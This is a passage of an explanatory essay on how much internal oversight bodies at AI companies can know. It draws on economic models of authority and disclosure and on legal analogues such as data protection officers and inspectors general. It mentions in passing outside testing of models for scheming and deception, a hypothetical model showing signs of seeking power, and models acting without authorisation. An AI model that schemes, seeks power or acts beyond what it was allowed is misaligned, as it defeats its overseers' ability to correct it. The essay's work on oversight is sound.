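# Information rights and the power of internal AI oversight bodies

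## Who checks an AI company from inside, and what they can be entitled to know

An internal oversight body is a group or officer, inside a company or attached to it, whose job is to check management's decisions. Most large companies have several, covering their accounts, their handling of personal data and the risks of their products. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have added bodies that review whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Some of these bodies can block a release, while others can only advise. They also differ in their information rights. An information right entitles its holder to receive information or to go and look for it, and management cannot lawfully or openly refuse. A director who is well informed only because the chief executive chooses to share information has no such right, since the chief executive can stop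 sharing it at any time.

### Three kinds of overseer

The law requires a statutory compliance body to exist and sets out what it can access. For example, European law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how the organisation handles personal data.

An audit committee is a group of independent directors that oversees a company's accounts and its auditors. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have one, and this requirement has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026.

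A safety council here means any body that an AI company sets up to review the safety of its models, whether its members are staff, directors or outsiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which sits within the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a release.

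The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets a company assign oversight of its most serious risks to a board committee, such as the audit committee, or to a separate council. But a company usually writes its safety council's rules and can usually change them.

### Where the information arises

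Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers test what it has learned to do along the way. These tests, called evaluations, give the first evidence of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The people who see the results first are often those who most want them to be good. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the same staff often build and evaluate the model, and that they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. They also have the model itself, and everyone else depends on them or their executives for access.

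Before release, the company runs a fuller set of tests, sometimes with a separate team or an outside organisation such as METR, which evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. In several of them, the report on the test results goes to management first. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, the reports went to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared their decision with the board.

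A company may also use a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, well before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, and it may not lead to a public release. Incidents can already happen at this stage. The model may do something nobody authorised, an employee may misuse it, or a thief may gain access to it. The team that runs the model will see these incidents first, if it is looking for them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external checks currently do not cover most of the risks of internal use before release.

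Companies that sign the European code must complete at least one full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. After that, news of incidents can come from almost anywhere, including users, the press, researchers and the police. The code's drafters warn that information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost before the company learns of the incident, so they want record-keeping in place beforehand. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to tell the EU's AI Office. That deadline is for informing regulators, and the company's own overseers could easily hear later.

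An overseer might have a right to three kinds of information. Pre-deployment evaluation access is the right to see test results before the company releases a model or uses it internally. An incident feed provides ongoing reports of accidents, near misses and staff concerns. Model access is the right to use or test the model, or to choose someone else to do so.

Gomez and colleagues sort an auditor's material into structural (organisation charts, policies), procedural (how the controls should work), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (test results, logs, the model). An auditor who sees only charts and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. That requires operational and technical material, which includes evaluation results, incident records and model access. This is also the most sensitive material a company has, since a leaked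 model could do great harm if misused. Management therefore has a legitimate security reason to refuse access, and sometimes security will be its real reason.

### Five questions to ask of an information right

A company can promise its overseers "access to safety information" and mean almost anything by it. Five questions help to pin the promise down.

An overseer may receive information automatically or only on request. To request it, the overseer has to suspect that it exists, which is a lot to expect with a technology whose abilities surprise its own makers. Amazon's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is one halfway case. Under it, the testing team reports any result above a danger threshold to senior leadership without being asked, but the rule doesn't cover results just below the threshold.

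An overseer needs information before the company makes the decision it bears on. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases that had already happened. The decision that matters may also be whether to begin internal deployment, in which case results that reach the overseer just before public release are already late.

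The information an overseer gets can be raw or summarised. Gomez and colleagues describe two outside reviews of OpenAI's work that show the range. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test one model, gpt-oss-120b, and worked from documentation alone. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, got time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two others, o3 and o4-mini, and could look for scheming there directly. Raw material is not always better, though, because a part-time director can use a four-page summary but probably can't use a million lines of logs.

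Auditors have long experience with information that passes through management before it reaches the people overseeing a company. Under the *Internal Audit Code of Practice* from the Chartered IIA, a UK professional body for internal auditors, auditors assess whether management properly reports all significant risks to the board. An earlier Chartered IIA code for financial firms put the papers that go to the board within the auditors' scope and called for the auditors' view to be "informed, but not determined" by management's.

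In the weakest case, management can refuse access without consequence. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors who cannot get technical access should offer only limited assurance and explain why, so that the board at least learns of the refusal. A law can go further, as in California, where a company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

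### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was among the first to apply this kind of thinking to AI companies. Schuett's argument starts with non-executive directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for information about the company. The executives may tell them what they want to hear, yet the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different.

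Schuett's remedy is an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. The auditors would sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company follows its safety policy. They could also hear from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

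These auditors have no veto and can only inform a board that does have power. Schuett is cautious about how much this would achieve. OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information before they fired him in 2023, but Schuett finds it hard to tell what an audit team would have changed.

### The claim and its rivals

Schuett argued only that AI companies need internal audit. A bolder claim is that an internal oversight body's power depends mainly on what it is guaranteed to know, and less on whether it can veto decisions. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is actual control over the decision. A committee that can block a release but never learns of the danger has only formal authority. A well-informed body with no veto can still persuade the chief executive, warn the board, or resign and explain why.

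Hardly anyone doubts that information helps an overseer, so the claim to test is that an overseer's power depends mainly on what it knows. If that is right, changing what a body knows, with all else fixed, should change a company's decisions more than changing the body's other features does. Evidence for the claim would include boards that had every power they needed but failed because they lacked the facts, and weak bodies that reversed a decision once they had the facts.

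OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could support the view that formal powers matter most. It presumably knows more about each model than most directors do, yet the chief executive can overrule it. Formal powers may also bring information with them. If a committee can block a release, the executives who want that release have to persuade it, so they will give it test results even if it has no guaranteed right to them. Access to information would then be little more than a by-product of the veto. Cases where management overruled well-informed advisers would support this view, as would cases where a body got better information only after it gained the power to block releases.

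Even establishing who holds formal power can be hard, as Anthropic's case shows. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a trust of financially disinterested trustees generally elects a majority of the board. But Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whom he interviewed, did not recall any explicit requirement that the board decide. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, but worries that this authority might not survive a missed revenue target.

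Other people would worry first about independence. An overseer may know everything and hold a veto, yet keep quiet because speaking up would lose them a job or a fortune. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Many directors of the nonprofit that now controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the commercial company, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Strong evidence for this worry would be cases where overseers had the facts and the power to act but did nothing, especially if others with the same facts and safer jobs did act.

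The remaining rival explanation is capacity, meaning time, staff and expertise. Information does not help an overseer who lacks the time to read it or the training to understand it. Schuett saw few candidates with a background in both AI and internal audit. The European code requires companies to give the people responsible for risk staff, money and computing power as well as access to information. Companies that sign the code will send the regulator, the AI Office, a great deal of information, but the code's chairs still urged that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people. If capacity is what matters, some overseers should have missed warnings that were already in their own files, and extra staff should improve results even when access stays the same.

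### What different kinds of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on this dispute, and they are useful for different questions. An economic model shows what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, if an executive knows more than the board and wants something slightly different, a model can show when the board does better to follow the executive's advice than to overrule it. The conclusion is certain given the assumptions, but real executives and directors may not resemble the ones in the model.

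Written policies show only what a company has promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on their published policies alone, and seven got zero for internal audit. Some companies may do more than their policies say, but others do less. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

Case reports can show a mechanism at work, such as whose desk a memo stopped on. But investigators write long reports about disasters, and almost nobody writes one when an overseer reads a test result and talks management out of a release. Cases therefore tend to make oversight look worse than it is, and they can't show how often any particular mechanism operates.

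Statistics can do that, because they give averages over many companies. But an average can mislead, since companies that keep their overseers well informed may also be better run in general. Researchers can avoid this problem with experiments in which they choose at random who receives the information, though the setting is usually artificial. There are also far too few frontier AI companies for a meaningful average, so the data have to come from other industries, and someone has to argue that the findings apply to AI companies.

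## Economic models of an overseer who can say no but does not know

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study the principal-agent problem between a boss and a subordinate. The boss can always overrule the subordinate but often doesn't, because an ignorant boss who interferes may make things worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Their examples include a board and its management, so the boss and subordinate can be read as an overseer and management.

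### A model of formal and real authority

The company can carry out at most one of several projects, which all look alike at first. The overseer's favourite project is worth B to it. Management's favourite, which may or may not be the same project, is worth aB to the overseer on average, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. Some projects are bad enough that an uninformed side would rather do nothing than guess.

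Both sides then investigate. With probability E, the overseer learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. Management finds out with probability e. The side without formal authority makes a proposal, and the side with formal authority decides.

Suppose the overseer has formal authority. If it is informed, it picks its own favourite and gets B. If it is not, but management is, management proposes its own favourite and the overseer approves, since aB is better than nothing. The overseer can therefore expect

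E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

Now suppose management has formal authority. Whenever it is informed, it picks its own favourite, whatever the overseer thinks. The overseer gets its way only if it is informed and management is not, so it can expect

e·a·B + (1 − e)·E·B

The difference between the two, E·e·(1 − a)·B, is what formal authority is worth to the overseer. It is zero if the overseer never learns anything (E = 0) or if the two sides always agree (a = 1). As Aghion and Tirole put it, authority "makes a difference only when both parties are informed".

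### A worked example

Let B be 100, a be 0.5 and e be 0.9, and ignore the cost of investigating. E is 0.1 for a poorly informed overseer and 0.6 for a well-informed one. With formal authority, for example, the poorly informed overseer expects 10 from the times it knows the facts and 40.5 from the times it approves management's proposal, or 50.5 in all.

| | Poorly informed (E = 0.1) | Well informed (E = 0.6) |
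|---|---|---|
| Without formal authority | 46 | 51 |
| With formal authority | 50.5 | 78 |

Authority adds 4.5 for the poorly informed overseer and 27 for the well-informed one. Better information adds 5 without authority and 27.5 with it. Economists call authority and information complements because each is worth more to an overseer who already has the other.

This gives little support to the claim that information matters more than the power to decide. Information alone beats authority alone by only 51 to 50.5, and would lose if the well-informed overseer had an E of 0.5. The gap is wider at the extremes, where an overseer that never learns anything gets 45 with or without authority, and one that always knows the facts gets 55 even without authority.

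The model probably undervalues information alone, because an informed overseer without authority can influence management only when management has no plan of its own. The overseer can't argue management out of a bad plan, warn anyone else or resign in public. The model also defines formal authority broadly, as the right to choose any project, while most safety councils that have a formal power can only block. In this version of the model, management's favourite project is never worse than doing nothing, so an overseer with only a veto would have no reason to use it.

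E depends on how hard the overseer looks, so it is also different from an information right. In the full model, the overseer looks harder when it has more at stake and when it trusts management less. A right to see test results makes looking easier, so the same hours of work reveal more. Capacity also matters. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with too many matters to watch learns less about each and approves proposals it would have rejected if it had known more. Independence matters too, because an overseer that has come to want what management wants sees less reason to check. A low E could therefore result from weak information rights, too little capacity or too little independence.

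Time pressure also lowers E. If the overseer can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, and every day of delay costs revenue, it will check less thoroughly the sooner the product will be out of date. If it trusts management enough, it won't check at all. This is worrying for AI companies, which replace their products quickly. A right to see results during training would let the overseer start earlier. If it learns of a launch only afterwards, it will step in only when the harm is larger than the cost of reversing the decision.

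### What closer checking does to management

The example kept e fixed at 0.9. In the full model, management chooses how hard to investigate, and it puts in less effort when the overseer is more likely to overrule it. If e falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as E rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the well-informed overseer with authority gets 68 instead of 78. That is still far better than the 50.5 it gets when E is 0.1, so the overseer should want the information.

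The answer changes if the two sides nearly agree, which is when closer checking is least needed and does the most harm. With a at 0.9 and the same fall in effort, better information lowers the overseer's payoff from 82.9 to 74.4. The overseer gains little from overruling a management that mostly shares its aims, and it loses the benefit of management's work.

This loss of initiative arises because management is searching for something new. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Hiding a test result from a safety council, or skipping a test that company policy requires, seems to belong with these cases. Deciding which unknown dangers to look for is more like the open search in the model. Managers who expect bad news to block a release have less reason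 to look for it, and a right to see existing results doesn't change that.

Giving the overseer formal authority can also make management less willing to share information. Suppose management could make the overseer's investigation easier by saying which few projects are worth a look. If management has formal authority, it gains by sharing this, because the overseer may come up with a good idea when management has none. If the overseer has formal authority, sharing makes it more likely that management will be overruled. Management then shares only if the overseer's favourite project would give it a share of its best payoff larger than e. In the example, if that share is also 0.5, it is well below 0.9, so management keeps quiet.

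A well-informed adviser without authority gets 51. If the company gives the adviser formal authority and management stops talking in response, E could drop to 0.1, and the adviser would then get 50.5, slightly less than before. With a guaranteed right to the same information, E would stay at 0.6 and the adviser would get 78, or 68 if management also made less effort. The size of the drop in E is invented, and Aghion and Tirole find that formal authority can encourage communication when interests are close. But where interests differ a good deal, their model gives a reason to guarantee access to information when a company grants a veto.

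### When the overseer refuses by default

Everything so far assumes that an overseer who knows nothing says yes. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that this depends on the payoffs they assume. If one of the likely projects would do the overseer real harm, the overseer can withhold approval until management proves that it is proposing a different one. The overseer may still not get its favourite project, but it avoids the worst outcome.

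That sounds closer to the release of a dangerous AI model. Suppose the overseer values a safe release at 100 and a dangerous one at −300, and one model in ten is dangerous. If it approves every model, it can expect 60 per model. If it knew which models were dangerous and blocked only those, it could expect 90. Blocking every model would give it 0, so it would prefer that to approving every model only if more than a quarter were dangerous.

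A veto may be enough to get the overseer from 60 to 90. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who knows facts about a product and can withhold them or be vague, but can't lie. A regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator is in a similar position. Suppose a product can score anywhere from 1 to 10 on a test. A salesman with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has a 9 at best, so one with a 9 does better to show it than to be taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on down, until silence can only mean the lowest score. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

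In the release example, management would show every safe result. The overseer would take silence as a sign of danger and block the model, so it would get its 90 without any information right. This is the best theoretical argument that formal power brings information with it. How suspicious real people are of silence has to be tested in the laboratory.

Even in theory, though, the overseer has to know that management is holding something back. Milgrom concedes that the model takes this to an extreme, since buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Managers often keep quiet about things that would not hurt the company to reveal, such as their forecasts of annual earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, by Dye (1985), attributes this to investors being unable to tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or doesn't have one.

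Suppose management tests only half of its models and the overseer can't tell which. Out of 100 models, 50 are untested, and 5 of those are dangerous. Management finds that 5 of the 50 tested models are dangerous too. If it shows only the good results, the overseer hears nothing about 55 models, of which 10, or about 18%, are dangerous. That is below the 25% at which refusing makes sense, so the overseer approves them all and is back at 60. With these numbers, silence justifies refusal only if management tests more than two-thirds of its models.

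If the overseer has a guaranteed right to a list of the tests management has run, but not to the results, it can assume the worst about any listed test that management says nothing about, and refuse. It still approves untested models, and overall it can expect 75, the same as if it had a right to see the results. This is useful for an AI company worried about security, because a list of tests is much less sensitive than the model or its logs. But it depends on management being unable to fake a good result and on the overseer being able to judge whether a test was any good.

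The overseer could also announce that it will refuse any model without a test result. If management still tested only half of its models, the overseer would get 45, less than it would get by approving everything. If the threat led management to test every model, the overseer would get 90. But management may not believe the threat, because an overseer who decides case by case does better to approve an untested model that is probably safe. A written rule against approving untested models would remove that choice. Less formal measures can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI's SSC requests data and this delays a release.

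So a veto with the right default can get the overseer much of the information that an information right would, and in this example it gets more than the list of tests does. But this works only for decisions that need the overseer's approval. If management can begin internal deployment without asking, the overseer has nothing to refuse and management loses nothing by keeping quiet. The same is true of an incident that happens months after release. In such cases the overseer needs a guaranteed right to be told.

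Managers can also mislead an overseer by choosing what it reads. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer can infer that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one shown, but not how bad they are. A part-time director who gets a short summary of a long test report is in much the same position. The director would benefit from a right to choose which results to read, together with help from someone who knows which ones to choose.

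### When the overseer cannot check what it hears

Milgrom's salesman can't lie, but an executive who tells a safety council that the safeguards will probably hold may be exaggerating, and the council may have no way to find out. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes models in which people can withhold information but not lie from models of "cheap talk", in which they can say anything without penalty.

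The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Crawford and Sobel (1982). *Lecture 4* (2024), by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky, works through a simple version that fits an AI company fairly well. Suppose an AI model's safety is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The overseer wants to permit exactly as much use as the model's safety justifies, so a model at 0.6 should get 0.6. Management knows the true value and always wants slightly more use than that, by an amount b.

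If the overseer believed exact figures, management would add b to each of them. The overseer would expect this and stop taking the figures at face value, so management can credibly report only a range. When b is 0.1, it can report only whether the model is above or below 0.3. The overseer then permits the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". Management with a model at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.65 for a model above 0.3 and 0.15 for a model below, so it gains nothing by lying.

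The closer the two sides' interests, the more detail the report can convey. With b at 0.05 there can be up to three different reports, and with b at 0.01 up to seven. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one, so the report tells the overseer nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that reports take this coarse form under much more general conditions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

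A right to receive management's own assessment helps the overseer little here, since the assessment will be as vague as it would have been without the right. Raw logs or model access would help much more, because the overseer could check management's claims. Penalties for false statements fall somewhere in between. They don't let the overseer see anything new, but they discourage management from exaggerating.

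Management would often gain from such a right too. In Wolitzky's version, the overseer's uncertainty harms both sides equally. Management can't fool the overseer on average, and it suffers when a vague report leads to a poor decision. Before it knows how a model will turn out, management would therefore benefit from being able to commit to showing the evidence, but it would regret that commitment after a bad result. This is a reason to put the right in writing early and make it hard to withdraw.

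A second source of information can also help. Wolitzky describes a decision-maker who acts on the reports of two informed advisers if they agree, and otherwise does something both advisers would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky admits that such an action may not exist in practice, and the advisers could also agree on a story beforehand. Still, the idea lends some support to Schuett's proposal that a board should hear from a head of audit as well as the chief risk officer. An incident feed that carries staff concerns straight to the overseer could help in a similar way.

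### Why executives tell strict boards less

Directors are supposed to both advise and monitor the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) study how this dual role affects the chief executive's willingness to share information. In their model, the chief executive knows which set of projects matters. The directors have time to investigate only one set, and if they pick the wrong one, they learn nothing useful. If the chief executive tells them where to look, they give better advice but are also more likely to take over the decision.

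Suppose the chief executive gains 4 from better advice and loses 20 if the board takes control of the decision. The chief executive will share information with the board as long as doing so raises the risk of losing control by no more than 20 percentage points. A more independent board is more likely to step in, so beyond a certain level of independence the chief executive stops sharing. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board that learns more, although in some cases they do best with a fully independent board, even though the chief executive tells it nothing.

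Adams and Ferreira conclude that making boards more independent is not enough unless they also get better access to information, which challenges the view that an overseer's power comes from its independence. They also consider why directors don't just punish a chief executive who keeps quiet. Their answer, which is close to Dye's, is that part-time directors may not know what to ask for, and sometimes the chief executive has nothing to tell them.

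Another solution is to give advising and supervising to separate boards. Companies in some European countries have two boards, one that manages and one that supervises. In the model, the chief executive talks freely to the board that only advises, however strict the supervising board is. But if the chief executive cares enough about control, the supervising board learns only what it finds out for itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a little like the advisory board. Because it can only recommend, management risks less by being open with it. That may be one reason an advisory body can be well informed and still be overruled.

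If a guaranteed right means the board will get the information anyway, the chief executive gains nothing by withholding it, and shareholders no longer have to choose a friendly board to keep the chief executive sharing information. But the right has to help directors work out where to look, which an incident feed might do and a right to ask questions would not.

Adams and Ferreira also assume that the chief executive gets the information without effort, so a stricter board never reduces how much the executive learns. In Aghion and Tirole's model, stricter oversight can reduce it, because management investigates less when it expects to be overruled. A company that gave its safety council full access to test results might therefore also have to require management to run the tests.

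## What the law guarantees compliance officers, inspectors and audit committees

Poorly informed overseers are a much older problem than AI, and legislators have tried several solutions. European law gives data protection officers access to the personal data an organisation uses. US law gives inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, access to agency records. Companies listed on US exchanges must give their audit committees several separate sources of information, and any director of a Delaware company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can inspect its records. In medicine, data monitoring committees follow the results of clinical trials while they are still running. Their rights come mostly from the trial's own rules and regulators' guidance, and only occasionally from a statute.

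The five questions to ask of an information right have quite different answers for these overseers.

| | Does information arrive unasked? | Is it in time? | Raw or summarised? | Does it pass through management? | What if management refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Yes, the organisation must involve the officer | Yes, on paper | Either | Mostly | A regulator can fine the organisation |
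| Inspector general | Mostly on request | Usually after the event | Raw | Records do, staff complaints don't | The inspector can tell Congress |
| Data monitoring committee | Yes, at set meetings | Yes, during the trial | Summarised, with more on request | No | Regulators may distrust the trial |
| Audit committee | Yes | Before the company files its accounts | Mostly summarised | Only the executives' own disclosures do | Regulators can punish executives and auditors |
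| Delaware director | No | Depends on when the director asks | Raw | Yes | A court can order access |

### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in organisations whose core business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires the organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data, and to provide resources and access to the data and the operations that use it. The organisation can't tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

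Article 35 gives the officer something close to pre-deployment evaluation access. Before an organisation uses data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the possible harm and ask for the officer's advice as it does so. Regulators' guidelines recommend that this advice cover whether to go ahead and with what safeguards. Article 39 also tasks the officer with monitoring how the organisation carries out the assessment.

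An organisation can still ignore its data protection officer's advice. A legal commentary, *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, notes that the officer can neither give instructions nor enforce compliance. Giving the officer a veto might even create a conflict of interests. In a 2023 case involving X-Fab Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice found that such a conflict may exist if an officer's other role lets them decide why and how the organisation uses personal data, since they would be checking their own decisions. Blocking a decision isn't quite the same as making one, but the ruling shows why a lawmaker might want to keep an overseer out of the decision altogether.

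In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how well these rules worked. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report covers 17,490 replies, about 15,100 from organisations and the rest from officers.

In the median country, 42% of respondents said the data protection officer always had enough information to do the job, and another 44% said the officer had enough most of the time. Only 23% said the organisation always consulted or involved the officer in data protection issues, although the law requires it in every case. Monitoring impact assessments was the task organisations assigned to officers least often, at 70%. About a third had the officer draft or carry out the assessments, which is management's job and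 leaves the officer reviewing their own work.

On average, 40% of officers said they always had enough information, compared with 55% of organisations, which had a reason to overstate how well they kept officers informed. Some of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed only one of the two groups. But officers gave similar answers in a 2024 survey by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection associations. Internal policies required consultation in 89% of cases, but only 15% of officers said their organisation consulted them all the time.

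Organisations seem better at following advice than at asking for it. In the EDPB's median country, 54% of respondents said the organisation followed the officer's opinions very well, and another 36% chose "good". That suggests the lack of a veto hurts these officers less than the lack of consultation, which fits the claim that information matters more than formal authority. The evidence is weak, though, because an organisation that consults its officer only when it expects to like the answer will follow most of the advice it gets. Only 35% always recorded their reasons when they went against the officer's advice, so outsiders would have trouble checking.

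The survey also supports the rival explanations. Fewer than half of the officers worked full-time in the role. The share of respondents who thought the officer's resources were sufficient was 91% where authorities surveyed only private organisations, compared with 66% where they surveyed only public bodies. In the median country, 14% said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. In the average country, 17% did not expect the officer to report to top management. An officer who is short of time, or who answers to a middle manager, may have trouble using information even with perfect access to it.

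Regulators can fine an organisation that shuts its officer out up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ten of the authorities had enforced the rules on officers before the survey. The Polish authority had fined an organisation partly for failing to involve its officer, while the Dutch authority had mostly treated an officer's weak position as an aggravating factor in cases about something else. The threat of fines gives officers more protection than a voluntary safety policy does, but an organisation could reasonably expect to go unpunished for leaving its officer out of a few meetings.

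Germany currently requires more organisations to have a data protection officer than the GDPR does, including any company where at least 20 people constantly work with personal data on computers. According to *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on the German law blog de lege data, the interior ministry proposed in November 2026 to drop these extra requirements from 2028. The draft would also limit special protection from dismissal to officers whom EU law requires. Officers appointed voluntarily would lose some job security but keep their information rights, because the GDPR's rules on access and independence would still apply to them. The EU may change the GDPR as well. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but they still have to negotiate the final text.

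### Inspectors general and the meaning of "all records"

The US Congress created inspectors general for a dozen federal agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978, and later extended the system to many more. An inspector general investigates an agency from inside and recommends changes, but can't order them. The Act also bars agencies from giving the inspector their own operating duties. But the inspector is largely independent, since the head of the agency generally can't stop an investigation. The inspector also has a right to "all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other material" about the agency's work.

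The Justice Department's inspector general started work in 1989 and for about two decades could rely on the law's general right to all records. In 2010, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, began to object. They argued that this right did not override other laws protecting the secrecy of grand jury proceedings, wiretaps and some credit information.

The dispute affected several reviews. One covered the department's use of material witness warrants, which allow the detention of people whose testimony it wants. Another covered national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a court order. A third covered Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns, hoping to trace the weapons. The attorney general or the deputy attorney general eventually gave permission in these cases. Michael Horowitz, who became the department's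 inspector general in 2012, told Congress that this did not solve the problem, because inspectors should not need permission from the people they inspect.

Delays continued when Horowitz's office reviewed how the department's law enforcement agencies handled allegations of sexual misconduct. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were slow to hand over complete records, and the office warned in its 2015 report that it could not be fully confident it had received everything relevant.

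The department could have refused openly under a section of the Act that lets the attorney general block an investigation to protect certain sensitive information, such as national security secrets. But the attorney general has to do so in writing, and Congress is then notified. By arguing over one set of documents at a time, the department slowed the inspector down without triggering that notice.

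In July 2015, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely backed the FBI's reading. It concluded that the secrecy laws allowed the inspector general to see protected material for many purposes, such as reviews connected to criminal law enforcement, but not for all purposes. It also concluded that the phrase "all records" was not explicit enough to override those limits. The Commerce Department soon cited the opinion to withhold confidential business information from its own inspector general.

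Congress settled the matter in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gives inspectors general a right to timely access despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly names them and limits their access. Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury material.

This episode comes fairly close to testing the claim about information, because the inspector general's formal powers stayed the same while access got worse and then better, and the reviews slowed when access got worse. It can't show whether faster reviews would have changed how the FBI behaved. It also shows how a general right to information can fail when it conflicts with a specific secrecy rule. An AI company could promise its safety council "all safety information" and later withhold some of it because of a security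 policy, a customer contract or a lawyer's advice.

Even complete access can't protect an inspector from removal. On 24 January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. A president has to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and the administration had given neither. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

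The White House dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), that February, a day after his office warned that the administration's cuts to the agency put hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of food aid at risk of spoiling or being diverted. The timing doesn't prove that the warning led to his dismissal, but other inspectors could conclude that a critical report might get them fired.

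The right to see records survived all this because it belongs to the office, so a replacement has it too. But a replacement who fears dismissal may not ask for the most awkward records, or may report on them more gently. This strongly supports the view that independence matters, since an information right is worth much less when management can easily replace the person who holds it. European data protection officers are in nearly the opposite position, because the law protects their jobs fairly well but organisations often don't involve them.

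### Data monitoring committees and the CAST trial

In many clinical trials, some patients get a drug and others get a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks the same. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, so their hopes can't influence the results. But if the drug is killing people, nobody treating them can see the pattern. A data monitoring committee watches for this. At set intervals, a statistician who knows which patients are in which group sends the committee separate results for each group.

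The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised in 2006 guidance that a trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, should not see these interim comparisons. The committee therefore has important information that management lacks. It usually can't stop the trial and can only recommend that the sponsor do so. FDA rules require such a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent, but large trials of treatments meant to save lives commonly have one.

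The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of what such a committee can find. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the trial in 1987. People who develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. CAST tested three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in patients whose extra beats had already responded to them.

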